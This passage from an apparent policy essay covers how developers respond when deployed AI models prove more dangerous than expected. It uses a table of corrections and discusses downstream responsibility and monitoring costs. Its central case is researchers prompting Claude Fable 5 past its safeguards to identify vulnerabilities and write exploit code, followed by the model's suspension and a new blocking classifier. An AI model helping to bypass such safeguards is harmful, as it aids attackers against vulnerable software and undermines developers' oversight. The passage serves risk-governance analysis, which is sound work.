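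Older models are often safer on average than a developer's newest one, but AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set. An old model could therefore be better at a particular dangerous task, and it may still have many users. A developer that tests only its newest model could miss this risk.

AISI is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more computing no longer lets a model solve harder tasks, and to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones. If this works, a developer could screen many old models with small budgets and reserve large budgets for the models close to a threshold.

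### What a developer can do about a dangerous gain

O'Brien and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, list ways to correct a deployment when a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. They apply to models that people use through the developer's own computers. The right-hand column is an assessment of how each would work against a dangerous scaffold:

| Correction | Examples | Likely effect |
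|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block some accounts, or serve only an approved list | Strong if the company knows who its users are |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Slows repeated attempts, but attackers can use many accounts |
| Restrict features | Filter outputs, reset sessions, shorten the model's working memory | Filters can block a known technique, but many scaffolds already save summaries to get around short memory |
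| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, limit access to tools | Hard to enforce if the tools run on the attacker's computer |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model from the market | Complete for that model, at a high cost to other users |

In one hypothetical scenario, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. This makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and criminals exploit them. The company restores the old limit for everyone except critical customers it approved beforehand, such as emergency services.

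O'Brien and colleagues recommend that, before releasing a model, a company write down which findings will lead to which actions, decide who has the authority to act, and agree on fallback systems with customers who depend on the model. They also recommend automating responses where a human decision would come too late. A company will still be reluctant to withdraw a model, because doing so costs money, damages its reputation, and may send its customers to a less careful rival. A model that runs in thousands of other products is also much harder to remove than the chatbot Tay, which Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after 16 hours, before anyone had come to rely on it.

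Developers can also apply restrictions from the start and relax them later. On September 1, OpenAI said it would limit the most advanced cybersecurity features of its Astra model to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Starting with few users keeps r small while the company learns what people can do with the model.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

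The most dramatic correction so far began on June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

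After learning of this, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and blocked requests go to the less capable Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Fortune (2026) confirmed that Fable 5 was again available worldwide.

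The episode shows that a company can withdraw a closed model within hours and return it with better safeguards in less than three weeks. It is less clear that the suspension prevented any harm. Amazon's technique let an ordinary user get more from Fable 5, but Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Still, the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* points out that the safeguards were supposed to block this kind of use. Anthropic describes this use as a borderline case that the safeguards blocked out of caution.

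Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", since probably no company can prevent every bypass. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the objection is a good one. If any unexpected finding is enough to withdraw a model, companies will either stop releasing models or stop looking for problems. The government gave no details of its concern in the order, so outsiders can't judge whether it had evidence that Anthropic lacked.

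The two sides had no prior agreement on how serious a finding has to be to justify each response. Anthropic has since begun drafting such an agreement with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a bypass on how much it lets attackers do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily attackers could find it.

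### Why public weights need the margin before release

None of these corrections works once a developer has published a model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable".

For a public model, the response time in the rule for the margin is, in effect, the rest of the model's useful life. If the model gains two tasks a month for three years, the margin is 72 tasks out of 100. Gains would probably slow as people ran out of ideas, and better defenses might make some of the tasks harmless, but a margin that is generous for a closed model can still be far too small for a public one.

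A developer could reduce the uncertainty by offering the model on its own servers for a year and publishing the weights only if nothing alarming turned up. Outsiders would find many of the easier improvements while the developer could still respond. They would miss others, because they couldn't freely fine-tune the weights until publication. The delay would also hold back researchers who need the weights for their work.

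Only defense remains after a model is published. Goemans and colleagues recommend measures that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### Who should act when someone else creates the gain?

A *downstream developer* is anyone who modifies another company's model, for example by fine-tuning it or building a scaffold. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, explain why it is hard to assign responsibility to one party. The original developer can't predict every modification, and the downstream developer may know too little about the model to recognize a new danger, especially without access to the weights. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

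| Party | What it can learn | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model works and, for closed models, how people use it | Retest, add safeguards, withdraw a closed model | Can't foresee every scaffold |
| System builder | What its own scaffold adds | Test the finished system before launch | May lack access, skill or money |
| Independent evaluator | Results from many companies' models | Compare methods and check developers' statements | Usually can't order a correction |
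| Cloud provider | Who rents computers and how heavily they use them | Investigate or cut off customers | Seldom knows what the computing is for |

Regulating every downstream developer would be impractical. By early 2025, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and most such changes are harmless. Williams and colleagues expect governments will have to require the original developers to reduce the risks from modification. They would add rules for downstream developers only where those developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They warn that if the original developer is solely responsible, it may forbid useful modifications to protect itself, and a regulator might have no way to act directly when the developer's safeguards fail.

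Goemans and colleagues think a system builder should take at least some responsibility when its product is significantly more capable than the model inside it. This is a sensible dividing line because the builder is the first to know about the gain. If a company's coding agent completes 50 of the 100 hacking tasks and the bare model completes 20, the company should test for misuse before launch and tell the model's developer. The maker of a language-learning app that adds nothing to the model's hacking ability shouldn't have to do either.

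The model developer should still do most of the retesting, because it has the money and is the only party that can correct a closed model for all users at once. Independent evaluators are also needed, because a developer that finds a dangerous gain in capability may have to withdraw its own product. When a model's weights are public, the cloud provider may be the only company with any control over a user, and it has none if the user has enough computers at home.

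### Cost, privacy and feasibility

At $10 per attempt, the computing for a retest with five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost only $5,000. Testing ten old models in three scaffolds every quarter would cost $600,000 a year, which a leading company could easily afford but a small one couldn't. Longer tasks cost far more. AISI mentions a software benchmark on which one model used up to a billion tokens. Staff who can build good scaffolds may be scarcer than computing, so it makes sense to start with the models that are closest to a threshold or have the most users.

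Privacy is a harder problem. Developers learn about misuse partly by reading what users type. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, which it says does real harm to its customer relationships. Cloud providers would have to intrude even further on their customers' privacy. Critics have called identity checks on cloud customers incompatible with privacy rules, and some customers encrypt their work so that the provider can't read it.

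False alarms make this worse. Suppose ten of a cloud company's million customers are planning attacks, and its detector flags 90% of attackers and 0.1% of innocent customers. It would flag nine attackers and about 1,000 innocent customers. Goemans and colleagues suggest combining signals, for example by inspecting a customer's records only if a content filter and an unusual rise in computing both point to misuse. If the second signal independently flagged 90% of attackers and 1% of innocent customers, both signals would flag about eight attackers and ten innocent customers. In practice the signals aren't independent, because legitimate security companies also write about attacks and use a lot of computing.

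Critics also argue that it is too early to build all this, and that a patchwork of duties for developers, system builders and cloud providers would waste resources and become box-ticking. Goemans and colleagues admit that some of these measures may prove impossible, but they don't want to wait until tests of models alone have been shown to fail. The five-step procedure mostly avoids this dispute because a model developer can start on it alone, with its existing staff and tests. Monitoring by cloud providers is the least developed part and should come last.

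### When a growing danger seems normal

Constantly revising expectations can get people used to danger. If each forecast is a little higher than the last, each new result can fall within the expected range, and nobody ever has an obvious reason to stop.

A bypass can become less serious as other tools improve, even if the model's behavior stays the same. In one example from Anthropic's draft scale for bypasses, someone tricks a model into finding Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The bypass would have been rated serious at that time, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would be rated zero today because every security scanner detects it.

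The zero is reasonable for Log4Shell, since defenders know about the flaw and can fix it. But the score for capability gain would also fall to zero if many other models could find a flaw that nobody had fixed. Attackers would gain nothing from this model, yet everyone would be in more danger than before any of the models existed. The comparison can also hide gradual change. If each new model lets attackers do 5% more than the best existing tool does, no single release looks serious, but fourteen in a row nearly double what attackers can do.

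Comparisons with existing tools are still useful for deciding whether to restrict one model, because blocking something that every competitor offers inconveniences defenders and hardly slows attackers. But these comparisons are a bad way to decide whether the overall level of danger is acceptable. For that, a developer or regulator needs a threshold based on harm.

Expectations and thresholds should change for different reasons. A forecaster should raise an expectation as soon as the evidence supports it and keep the old forecast on record. A threshold should rise only if people have become better protected, for example because hospitals have patched their servers.
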